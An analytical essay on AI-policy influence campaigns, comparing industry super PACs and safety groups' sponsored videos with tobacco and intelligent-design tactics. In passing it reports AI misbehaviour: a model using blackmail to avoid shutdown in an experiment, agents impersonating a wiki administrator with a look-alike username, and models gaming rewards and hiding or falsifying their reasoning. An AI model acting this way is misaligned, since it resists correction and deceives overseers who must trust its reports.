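Some hidden campaigns that get mixed up with the dispute over AI risk are actually about chip exports. In January, Model Republic suspected in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* that someone was paying conservative commentators to oppose the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on exports of AI chips. It compared the posts to an earlier campaign in which a company supplied talking points and paid influencers $1,000 or more for each post defending the use of food aid to buy soda. The similarity suggests payment, but commentators also copy each other without being paid. In November, in *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, Model Republic traced a network that promoted Nvidia to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed down. The accounts were fake, but the dispute was about whether Nvidia should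 be free to sell chips abroad.

Covert accounts have also worked against the industry. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that X found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted in ways that could manipulate American debate on AI and energy. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, are both building data centres, so they have a reason to draw attention to foreign opposition. If their findings are correct, a hidden sponsor was stirring up opposition to data centres, but it was not an AI safety group. The 200 accounts also don't explain why many Americans dislike the data centres near their homes.

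### The creators who warn about AI

AI safety groups pay creators too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described their methods in April 2026. ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns about superintelligence, had received just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to collaborate on got 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, which got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since starting a digital media programme in 2025, and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output was about AI's effects on society.

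All of this resembles Build American AI's campaign in that the sponsor wants an audience that trusts somebody else. Green said in a statement that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but wanted his viewers to hear a range of views. So viewers could not safely assume that the sponsored episode reflected his own view.

The safety groups' message is often blunt. ControlAI's collaborations have titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who makes AI safety videos and spoke at an event for the fellows, described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said it did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but a viewer who saw only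 the title would think the main finding was worse than it was. Other sponsored videos are much milder, covering subjects such as how researchers measure AI's progress.

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute talked openly to the newspaper about their payments, and it reported no attempt to hide them. Critics of the industry's campaign should still check whether each video showed viewers who had paid for it, because telling a journalist about a payment doesn't inform the people watching.

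### Is anyone staging a scientific debate?

The second of the five tests is whether campaigners take a dispute to outsiders and describe it as a debate among scientists. One way to find out is to sort their messages by whether they deny the science, attack the motives or character of the people who report it, or change the subject.

| Campaign | Main message | Kind of message | What the audience could learn about the sponsor |
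|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's election ads | Often a candidate's record for or against Trump | Change of subject | The super PAC's name; its donors are in federal filings |
| Build American AI's influencer videos | Chinese AI threatens Americans | Change of subject | Nothing, where the posts were undisclosed |
| "John Doomer" | People who fear AI are violent and absurd | Attack on character | A false identity |
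| Acutus, in its articles on AI | Critics of AI are extremists, and states should not regulate it | Mostly attacks on motives and character | A false claim of independence |
| Urban Legend's campaigns on AI | AI companies are "woke"; chip sales to China are good | Attacks on motives and changes of subject | Usually nothing |
| Public First Action's election ads | Often a candidate's record for or against Trump | Change of subject | The super PAC's name; the non-profit need not name its donors |
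| AI safety groups' sponsored videos | Advanced AI could escape control | AI risk claim | Sponsors acknowledge the payments in public |

None of these campaigns mainly denies the science, though a few come close in places. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI's and Meta's side of the industry accuse the AI safety community of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. That accusation could lead people to conclude that the danger is invented. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found the same emphasis on motives in over 10,000 posts on X. But an accusation about motives differs from a claim that scientists have examined the evidence and found it insufficient.

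The investigators were mostly looking for secret payments, so they may have missed campaigns that make scientific claims openly. Koltai's finding that the ads often leave out AI also doesn't show what the remaining ads say about it. Still, if disputing the evidence were the industry's main tactic, it should be easy to find in two dozen influencer campaigns and a news site built for propaganda.

The ID movement talked about science because it had to convince courts, and the cigarette companies did so because they needed smokers to stay unsure. A super PAC that wants fewer AI laws needs legislators' votes, which it can get by making legislators afraid of losing their next primary. It doesn't need to change what voters believe about superintelligence. On this test, the industry's known campaigns do not match "teach the controversy" because, although they take their case to outsiders, they mostly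 don't present it as science.

The AI safety groups do make scientific claims to the public, so the test is more relevant to them. They would fail it by exaggerating agreement, rather than doubt, if they said that scientists agree about extinction, since the surveys show that researchers don't. The video title "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" presents the danger as real without indicating how many experts doubt it. A title has no room for that, but the video does, and its sponsor can ask for it.

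### Can the audience see who paid?

The industry's campaigns do much worse on the fifth test, which is whether a campaign hides its sponsor or its real purpose. The sockpuppet accounts and undisclosed videos do this, and so does the site Acutus, whoever paid for it. These probably cost little compared with the election ads, whose donors are on record. But their sponsors have less excuse for them, because inventing a reporter is a deliberate deception.

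The sponsor has twice blamed an outside vendor, and both times that may be true. Plagiarism Today observes that super PACs, consultants and public relations firms work at enough distance from one another that each can deny knowing what the others did. The explanation is less convincing for the influencer videos, because Lorenz reported that the agency running them answered directly to Vlasto, one of the two men who run Leading the Future. Even if the vendors were responsible, a group that keeps hiring vendors who deceive people is at least careless in choosing or supervising them.

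Several child-safety organisations left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they realised that OpenAI was funding it, according to Transformer. The coalition focused on protecting children, so it was not spreading doubt about AI's harms. But the public was unlikely to know more about its funding than its own members did.

No comparable case of false identities or secret payments has come to light among the AI safety groups. This may be partly because fewer people have looked, since the Midas Project and Lorenz have concentrated on the industry. Public First Action's unnamed donors are a real gap in disclosure, but such gaps are legal and common, and they differ in kind from inventing a person.

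A campaign's purpose is harder to judge than its sponsorship. Leading the Future says on its website that it wants lighter regulation of AI, and Public First Action says on its own that it wants more. But the Utah voter who saw the ad about MAGA learned nothing about AI from it, just as an Ohio school board heard about critical thinking from people who wanted to overthrow materialism. Both networks advertise on other subjects because AI would win them fewer votes.

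## Claims of suppression and conspiracy on each side

Advocates of intelligent design (ID) had to explain why almost no biologists agreed with them, and they said the profession silenced dissent. People who dispute AI risk have much less to explain, because many AI researchers share their doubts. LeCun has no trouble getting his views reported, and Kapoor and Narayanan helped with the International AI Safety Report. A campaign that wants an eminent sceptic can quote one, so it has little need to claim that others are afraid to speak. It would also struggle to claim that governments won't listen, since Sacks has advised a president who called the danger a hoax.

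The best-documented complaint of exclusion comes from people who think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Shortly before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, more than 100 unions, charities and individual experts wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to complain that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affects most. The government's published list of participants included a few critics of this kind, such as the AI Now Institute, alongside the big AI companies. The signatories had a fair point about the balance, but the government had not excluded their side completely.

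Dissenters within the AI safety movement can also face social penalties. One person whose salary had once come from a philanthropic grant was accused of betrayal for working to accelerate AI, and replied that the grant had never mentioned slowing it down. Such quarrels are unpleasant, but this one does not resemble typical censorship, because the reply appeared on a forum that the accusers read.

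### Concern that somebody paid for

The industry's defenders more often make the reverse claim, that people worry about AI only because donors pay for the worry. Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" was an early version, and others followed in 2026. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion* (Curtis, 2026) attributed conservative opposition to AI and data centres to the left. In October, *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published in the student newspaper the Stanford Review, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

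The Foundation for Freedom Online describes the whole field as a loop in which AI companies commission tests of their models, safety groups produce alarming results, philanthropists subsidise the journalists who report them, and the resulting fear gives the testers more power.

Johnson, of the ID movement, said that biologists agreed about evolution because they were enforcing a dogma. These writers similarly say that people agree about AI risk because somebody paid them. Either belief lets a person dismiss expert opinion without examining the evidence for it.

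Parts of the claim are documented. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, AI safety groups have approached creators including the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who Is Manufacturing Our AI Anxiety?", 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute put $8 million into advertising in key states. It also describes a web page where a public relations firm openly recruits builders, teachers, parents and veterans to appear in videos for a campaign called Protect What's Human.

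The same article reports that on 5 September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who makes popular science videos, said a lobbying group had offered her a lot of money to tell viewers that AI would kill them. She said the group would not reveal who was funding it, and that it had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and specified how frightened she should look. She refused. She also said that other people pay creators to be optimistic about AI, and that most such deals stay hidden.

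If her account is accurate, somebody was trying to pay for alarming content about AI, as Build American AI paid for videos about China. But without the group's name, nobody can trace the money to an AI safety donor or to anyone else.

There is also some truth to the loop, because researchers do set up some of the alarming results. Huxiu points out that in one Anthropic experiment a model used blackmail 96% of the time, but only after the researchers had closed off every acceptable alternative. Under normal conditions the rate was zero, which many headlines left out. But no safety group staged the July attack on Hugging Face.

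### Documented acts and inferred conspiracies

When Richard Sternberg complained of retaliation over Meyer's article, he named the Smithsonian Institution, so people could investigate. The broader claim that biologists were hiding their doubts about evolution rested on the fact that they didn't express any. Three questions separate complaints of these two kinds, whichever side makes them:

1. Is there a named act, in which a particular person or organisation did a particular thing?
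2. Is there a record of it, such as a contract, an email or a court filing, that someone other than the accuser can examine?
3. Could the account be shown false? The accuser should be able to name a finding that would make them withdraw it.

Evidence that somebody applied pressure does not show that the person under pressure was right about AI or anything else. A complaint of suppression may also be true before there is evidence to support it, as the tobacco companies' critics were right long before anyone leaked a memo.

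A long investigation can pass the first two questions throughout and still fail the third. The Foundation for Freedom Online documents that in 2021 Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, sent Facebook's Oversight Board ideas for limiting Donald Trump's account without banning it, including delaying his posts by seven days. In 2023 OpenAI appointed Ovadya to a committee for a grant programme on how the public could help set rules for AI. Anyone can look up both facts, and someone who dislikes his ideas about Facebook may reasonably dislike the appointment, but neither fact shows that anyone is producing fear of AI on purpose. It is also hard to think of a test result that would count against the loop, because someone who believes in it can read an alarming result as the evaluators seeking more business and a reassuring one as a favour to the companies that hired them.

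A narrower version of the charge is stronger. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* accuses the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gives newsrooms grants to cover AI, of deliberately shaping that coverage. It argues that readers don't know about the money, partly because most of them scroll past the disclosure at the end of the articles. Dossier is probably right that most people miss it. A researcher could test the charge by taking reporters who received Tarbell funding and comparing their funded stories with their other stories on the same subjects. The result would also matter to critics of the AI industry, because Tarbell publishes Transformer, which has done much of the reporting on the industry's super PACs.

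### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Both kinds of accusation appeared in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He said they were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". By the next day the post had more than 115 million views.

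Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares vested, so he gave them up. He pointed out that he now had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a good answer to people who think insiders exaggerate the danger to enrich themselves, but it is incomplete because he still has equity in OpenAI.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. Axios called him a whistleblower, a term usually used for someone who reports wrongdoing, but Coxon offered a forecast about AI and a claim about what his colleagues believe.

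Outsiders can check Coxon's claim about his colleagues by asking them. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger doesn't speak for all of Coxon's colleagues, but he holds a senior post and was admitting something unflattering about his employer.

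A week after the announcement, the veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a less flattering account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He argued that Coxon had worried about AI for years and had belonged to the effective altruist network before he joined either company. According to Goertzel, Coxon chose when to go public, and the network helped him take advantage of the timing. Goertzel granted that Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt" and that he had real technical ability, with a silver medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

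Goertzel's point about timing has some merit. Outsiders learn more about what is inside a laboratory from an engineer who joins without worries and leaves terrified than from one who was already worried when he arrived. But this affects only how much weight to give Coxon's change of heart, if he had one, and not Hubinger's reply. Someone who already feared AI may also have had good reasons.

### Who booked the interviews?

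On 24 September the technology news site Pirate Wires made a more specific accusation on X. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reproduces the post on Free Republic, a conservative forum. According to Pirate Wires, Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation, but unnamed sources said that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent clients in AI safety, was booking his interviews. One source, whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

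These are separate claims. A person who becomes famous overnight may well accept help with his calls, so the booking of interviews would be unremarkable if Coxon hadn't denied it. The booking of Soares matters more, because if it happened before the announcement, somebody at the firm probably knew about it in advance. If Coxon was already working with the firm when he issued his denial, he misled the public about who was helping him, but he could also have told the truth and hired the firm afterwards.

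Pirate Wires named a firm and described what it did, so the producers who booked Coxon could disprove the account if it were false, because they know who contacted them and when. But the post cites no emails, contracts or named witnesses that readers could check. Coxon's interviews are public, and he did resign and lose his unvested shares, but the account of the firm's role rests on anonymous sources. Even those sources did not say that the firm wrote the warning or persuaded him to resign.

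The claim that publicists created the reaction is weaker still. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that people had long been saying much the same thing without this effect. If good publicity were enough, one of the earlier warnings should have spread as far. By September, however, readers knew that AI agents had broken into real companies that summer, which may have made a familiar warning more believable.

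### Model Republic and the 10,000 tweets

On 25 September Tyler Johnston, writing in the Midas Project's publication Model Republic, turned the accusation of a coordinated campaign against Coxon's critics. Johnston asked whether the backlash was honest scepticism about rich donors or a campaign with links to the industry.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He then sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking the AI evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All of these had been around for some time, but according to Johnston, each spiked straight after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay in favour of slower development.

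He concluded that an overlapping network of accounts had produced and amplified much of the backlash. The network included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the podcast that Sacks co-hosted. He acknowledged that well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, and that they deserve scepticism. He also found critics with no known ties to the industry, such as the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few of these critics were on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who thinks the fears are industry hype.

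The identities of the loudest accounts are useful evidence, because anyone can look up who runs Leading the Future. The conclusion about their share of the backlash is less certain, because Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing the narrative and studied those. Suppose 2,000 people criticise Coxon, and 50 of them work for the industry and post all day. A search for the most active critics would find mostly industry accounts, even though 97.5% of the critics have no connection to the industry. A random sample of critical posts would give a better estimate of the industry's share.

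The spike doesn't show coordination either. Everyone who agreed or disagreed with Coxon had a reason to say so that week. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read programming blog, linked to a reply that disagreed with him, "The contagion of fear" by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill. Evidence of coordination would be something like shared drafts or payments. In November Model Republic did find signs of payment for posts promoting attacks on "AI doomers", but those campaigns had been running for more than a year, so they can't explain why the backlash began in September.

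The number of posts is also weak evidence of whether they persuaded anyone. DiResta, who studies influence operations, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that Twitter uncovered six networks of fake accounts linked to China and Iran during the 2022 American midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) did not receive a single like. DiResta concludes that effort is not evidence of impact. The point applies equally to a publicist's bookings and to Johnston's tweets. Even likes can mislead, since Obsolete reports that Johnston had earlier caught pornographic bot accounts boosting posts from groups that Leading the Future backs.

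Johnston has a stake in this dispute. The Midas Project exists to investigate AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. He is open about which side he is on, and argues that the accusation of a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". His evidence indicates that people with an interest in less regulation promoted the backlash heavily, often under their own names. That is lobbying, and it doesn't show that the other critics were insincere, just as ControlAI's sponsorships don't show that Coxon was insincere.

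### Pressure on the companies' critics

People who warn about AI have also complained of suppression, and their best example is OpenAI's former exit agreements. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign, although the equity made up most of his family's wealth.

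Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing this, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI that power and carried his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

This claim passes every test. The company required a particular promise, the contracts exist, and Altman could have refuted the story by producing different ones. The case is also a reason to be careful about treating silence as evidence. Former OpenAI staff made little public criticism before May 2024, but that doesn't tell us whether they had few worries or what they would have said. Some may have had nothing to add, and some may have wanted to complain about their managers rather than about extinction.

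OpenAI's subpoenas are a harder case. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had demanded documents from the advocacy group Encode and six other non-profits that had criticised it. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, claiming that it had strayed from its non-profit mission, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the demands on X, saying the company found it suspicious that several organisations also opposed its restructuring after Musk sued.

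Nobody disputes that OpenAI sent the subpoenas, but people disagree about why. A company being sued may legitimately ask whether its opponent is paying for apparently independent support, and Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit. That reason is weaker for groups that had only criticised the restructuring in public. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, California's AI safety law, which had no obvious connection with Musk's complaint.

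A small charity has to pay lawyers to answer such a demand, so it may hesitate to criticise the company again. That effect is real whether or not OpenAI intended it. To show intent, the charities would need internal messages like those disclosed in the tobacco lawsuits.

Kwon's reasoning also deserves the scrutiny that other conspiracy claims get. Like Sacks, he saw several groups agree and suspected a hidden organiser, but they could have agreed because they all disliked the restructuring. In Kwon's favour, a subpoena can test his suspicion. He would be right about any groups it showed Musk had paid, and he should drop the suspicion if it found no payments.

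### Evidence that the companies hold back

Some complaints are about missing evidence rather than silenced people. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. To pass as the site's administrator, they registered a nearly identical username with one Cyrillic letter in it. The incident became public in September, and Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months.

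The wiki's history records when the agents made their edits, and Willison traces the first test edits to 11 May. But these dates don't show when anyone at OpenAI noticed the edits, so Moody is right to write "seems". An internal report or a message from the employee who found the edits would settle whether the company withheld the information.

Anthropic's redactions are better documented because the evaluator announced them. In November 2026 METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which the company gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,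 saying that publication could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's reason for the deletions is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to its competitors. It is also convenient, because the deletions protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing the missing passages, but METR has seen them and could object publicly if Anthropic's explanation were false. METR has shown some willingness to object, writing that month that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

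The tobacco companies' lawyers stopped unwelcome research before it began, and readers never learned which studies were missing. METR published its unwelcome conclusion and disclosed that evidence was missing, which makes a charge of conspiracy hard to sustain, but readers still can't check its estimate. Sceptics who doubt that AI research is accelerating can reasonably ask for the data, and until a second evaluator sees it, they can be told only that METR has examined it.

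## Differences in incentives, audiences and results

Cigarette companies that blocked studies had products to protect, as do AI companies that redact studies. The Discovery Institute had no product, but its donors wanted a more religious culture. Because the Constitution kept religion out of science classes, the institute had to present its case as scientific.

The cigarette companies had a commercial reason to talk about science, since a smoker who was sure that cigarettes caused cancer might stop buying them.

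Leading the Future, by contrast, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). To get these, it needs legislators' votes. Legislators can vote against a bill for any reason, and their votes count equally whether or not they think AI is harmless. A state senator who believes that AI could kill millions of people may still oppose a safety bill because companies would struggle to follow fifty different state laws, because she fears helping China, or because a super PAC might spend $8 million to defeat her.

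A campaign against a bill therefore doesn't need to dispute any science. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. A campaign may also dispute the evidence, as some opponents of California's SB 1047 did, but it can defeat a bill even if it loses that argument.

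| | Intelligent design | Tobacco | Campaign for lighter AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sponsors want | A more religious culture | Sales, and no liability for the harm | Light rules, the same in every state |
| Whom they must persuade | School boards and judges | Smokers, legislators and juries | Legislators, and voters in selected races |
| What they need people to believe about the science | Biologists disagree about evolution | The link with disease is unproven | Nothing in particular |
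| What counts as success | Doubts about evolution taught in biology classes | Another year without regulation | State bills dropped, or a federal law that overrides them |
| Who pays if the sponsors are wrong | Pupils | Smokers and their families | The public, and in the worst case the sponsors too |

The last row leaves out the error of regulating too strictly, and here AI differs from tobacco. If governments had restricted cigarettes and the cancer research had been wrong, the public would have lost a pleasure and the companies a lot of money. A needless restriction on AI might delay a useful drug, and patients might die waiting for it without knowing that the rule had harmed them. So the sponsors of the AI campaign can make a public-interest argument that the cigarette companies could not. That argument may still be wrong, and the sponsors would profit from light rules whether or not it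 is right.

### A company that pays for stricter rules

The AI industry also funds the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules. In the announcement, Anthropic warned that powerful AI systems could act against their users' intentions and outside their control, an unusual warning for a company to give about the kind of product it sells. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million. Axios (2026) reported that the company's reason was the growing power of AI models, including its own Mythos model.

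Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending either gift on elections, but that condition can't prevent the gifts from freeing up other money for elections. If a group has $10 million for education and $10 million for elections, and a donor gives it another $10 million for education only, the group can move its original education money to elections and still obey the donor. Nobody has shown that Public First Action did this.

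People connected with Anthropic have also given election money directly. Sledge reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First network. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million to help Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In April the company set up a conventional political action committee. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that the committee will give to both parties. Only employees fund it, and each may give at most $5,000 a year.

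Still, Public First Action doesn't rely on Anthropic alone for money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had given $20 million of the more than $80 million the group had raised, so at least three-quarters had come from elsewhere.

Cigarette makers mostly took the same public position after 1953. The nearest parallel to Anthropic is Philip Morris, which supported the 2009 law that let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Smaller rivals complained that the law would protect the market leader, and people make the same complaint about Anthropic. But Philip Morris supported regulation decades after scientists had established that smoking was harmful, whereas Anthropic is asking for rules against dangers that many AI researchers doubt.

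This split makes it hard to say that "the AI industry" is campaigning to manufacture doubt about the dangers of its own products, because its money funds both opposition to safety laws and warnings about AI. Neither network represents everyone who is worried about AI. A person who wants companies to stop building more powerful AI would find little to support in either light regulation or what Anthropic calls "sensible AI safeguards".

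### What employees told Axios

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) suggested that some of the companies' staff were more worried than either network's advertising would lead voters to think. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The models had reportedly been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

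The sources described two technical problems. The first involves reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models. A model tries a task many times and gets a reward when it passes a test, and a more capable model is better at earning the reward without doing what the developers meant, including by getting round a safety rule. The second involves the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, which developers have relied on reading. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

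Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but we can't tell from them what share of the staff agree. The two companies employ thousands of people, and a worried employee has more reason to call a journalist than a contented one. Readers can't check the internal tests either. But as Mills reports their replies, neither company denied that staff had these doubts. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

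The sources also told Mills that executives were out of touch with the danger, and that they feared the executives would put profit before safety. A company would be unlikely to spread those claims to promote itself, even though a model too powerful to release sounds impressive and critics of the industry have called earlier announcements advertising.

The tobacco companies' lawyers privately accepted what the companies' advertisements disputed. At the AI companies, private worries and public statements agree. Sam Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic quoted Amodei's warning that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The obvious inconsistency is that both companies continue to build stronger models despite these statements.

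The positions of OpenAI's leaders are also in tension. Its chief executive praises limits on development, while its president is among the biggest donors to a super PAC that wants light regulation. A person could hold both views consistently by favouring limits that companies agree among themselves and opposing state laws. But a legislator could reasonably be confused about OpenAI's position on regulation.

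### Who writes the safety research

Much of the published evidence about AI's dangers comes from the companies that build it. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues worked with the Social Science Research Council to collect 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. The team classed 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

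By that count the companies wrote about a third of the safety research, but other researchers cite their work much more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Across all their generative AI papers, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22. (Many papers have authors from several institutions, so for these figures Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper and half its citations.)

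The companies' safety research concentrates on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues found much less on what happens when people use the products. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks, with these results for some of the topics:

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University papers for each company paper |
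|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI research | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

The companies did relatively little research on misinformation and medicine and a relatively large amount on accuracy, which is roughly what one would expect from their commercial interests. Customers complain when a chatbot makes things up, so a company wants to fix it. A company has less to gain from publishing evidence that its chatbot helps people write phishing emails. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over teenagers who harmed themselves.

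But the universities neglected the same topics. All the high-risk areas together made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities', so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues offer two others. Outside researchers can't see the records of how people use the products. Strauss and colleagues also think the idea that the main danger is a future AI acting on its own first shaped the companies' research and later spread to universities. Their data on publications can't be used to tell why researchers chose their topics, so both explanations are guesses, though the one about access is hard to dispute.

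The study partly supports the claim that talk of catastrophe has drawn attention away from present harm, but it gives less support to the comparison with tobacco. The cigarette companies' research council paid for research on topics other than the danger of cigarettes, whereas the AI companies publish a great deal about how their own models misbehave. Readers risk becoming dependent on the companies for this work, because outsiders would find it difficult to replace if a company published less of it. Strauss and colleagues saw some signs that publication declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

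Several features of the method could have affected the results. The researchers used OpenAI's models to help sort the papers, and their keyword search would have missed any paper that used different words. They also left out non-profit evaluators, government institutes and all other universities, so the companies' share is a third of this sample, not of the whole field. The citation counts probably understate the companies' influence, because the data omitted an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. The sample ends in March 2025, before most of the incidents that now dominate the discussion.

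### The race that Alex Bores lost

The clearest test of the industry's political money was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Bores came second in the primary, which was the most expensive House primary of the year because outside groups of all kinds spent over $40 million on it.

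Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did. But the AI money supporting him was nearly twice the AI money opposing him, so the result doesn't show that money decided the race. Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so a voter who supported AI regulation could have chosen either man.

The campaign may have been aimed at legislators outside Manhattan. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes one purpose of the spending as punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules. Bores warned that it would deter others from trying. If he is right, Leading the Future could succeed without changing any voter's mind, because legislators elsewhere would decide against writing a bill. Bills that nobody introduced are hard to count, but researchers could ask legislators who had considered one.

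The spending may also have provoked its opponents. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the vote. Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at super PACs that attack supporters of regulation, though that explanation also serves their cause.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Many of the candidates they supported in close races lost. The table lists some contests for which Sataua or White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported spending by the two main camps.

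| Race | Spending by Leading the Future's side | Spending by Public First's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Sam Forstag (Democrat), after Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | – | Don Davis (Democrat) |
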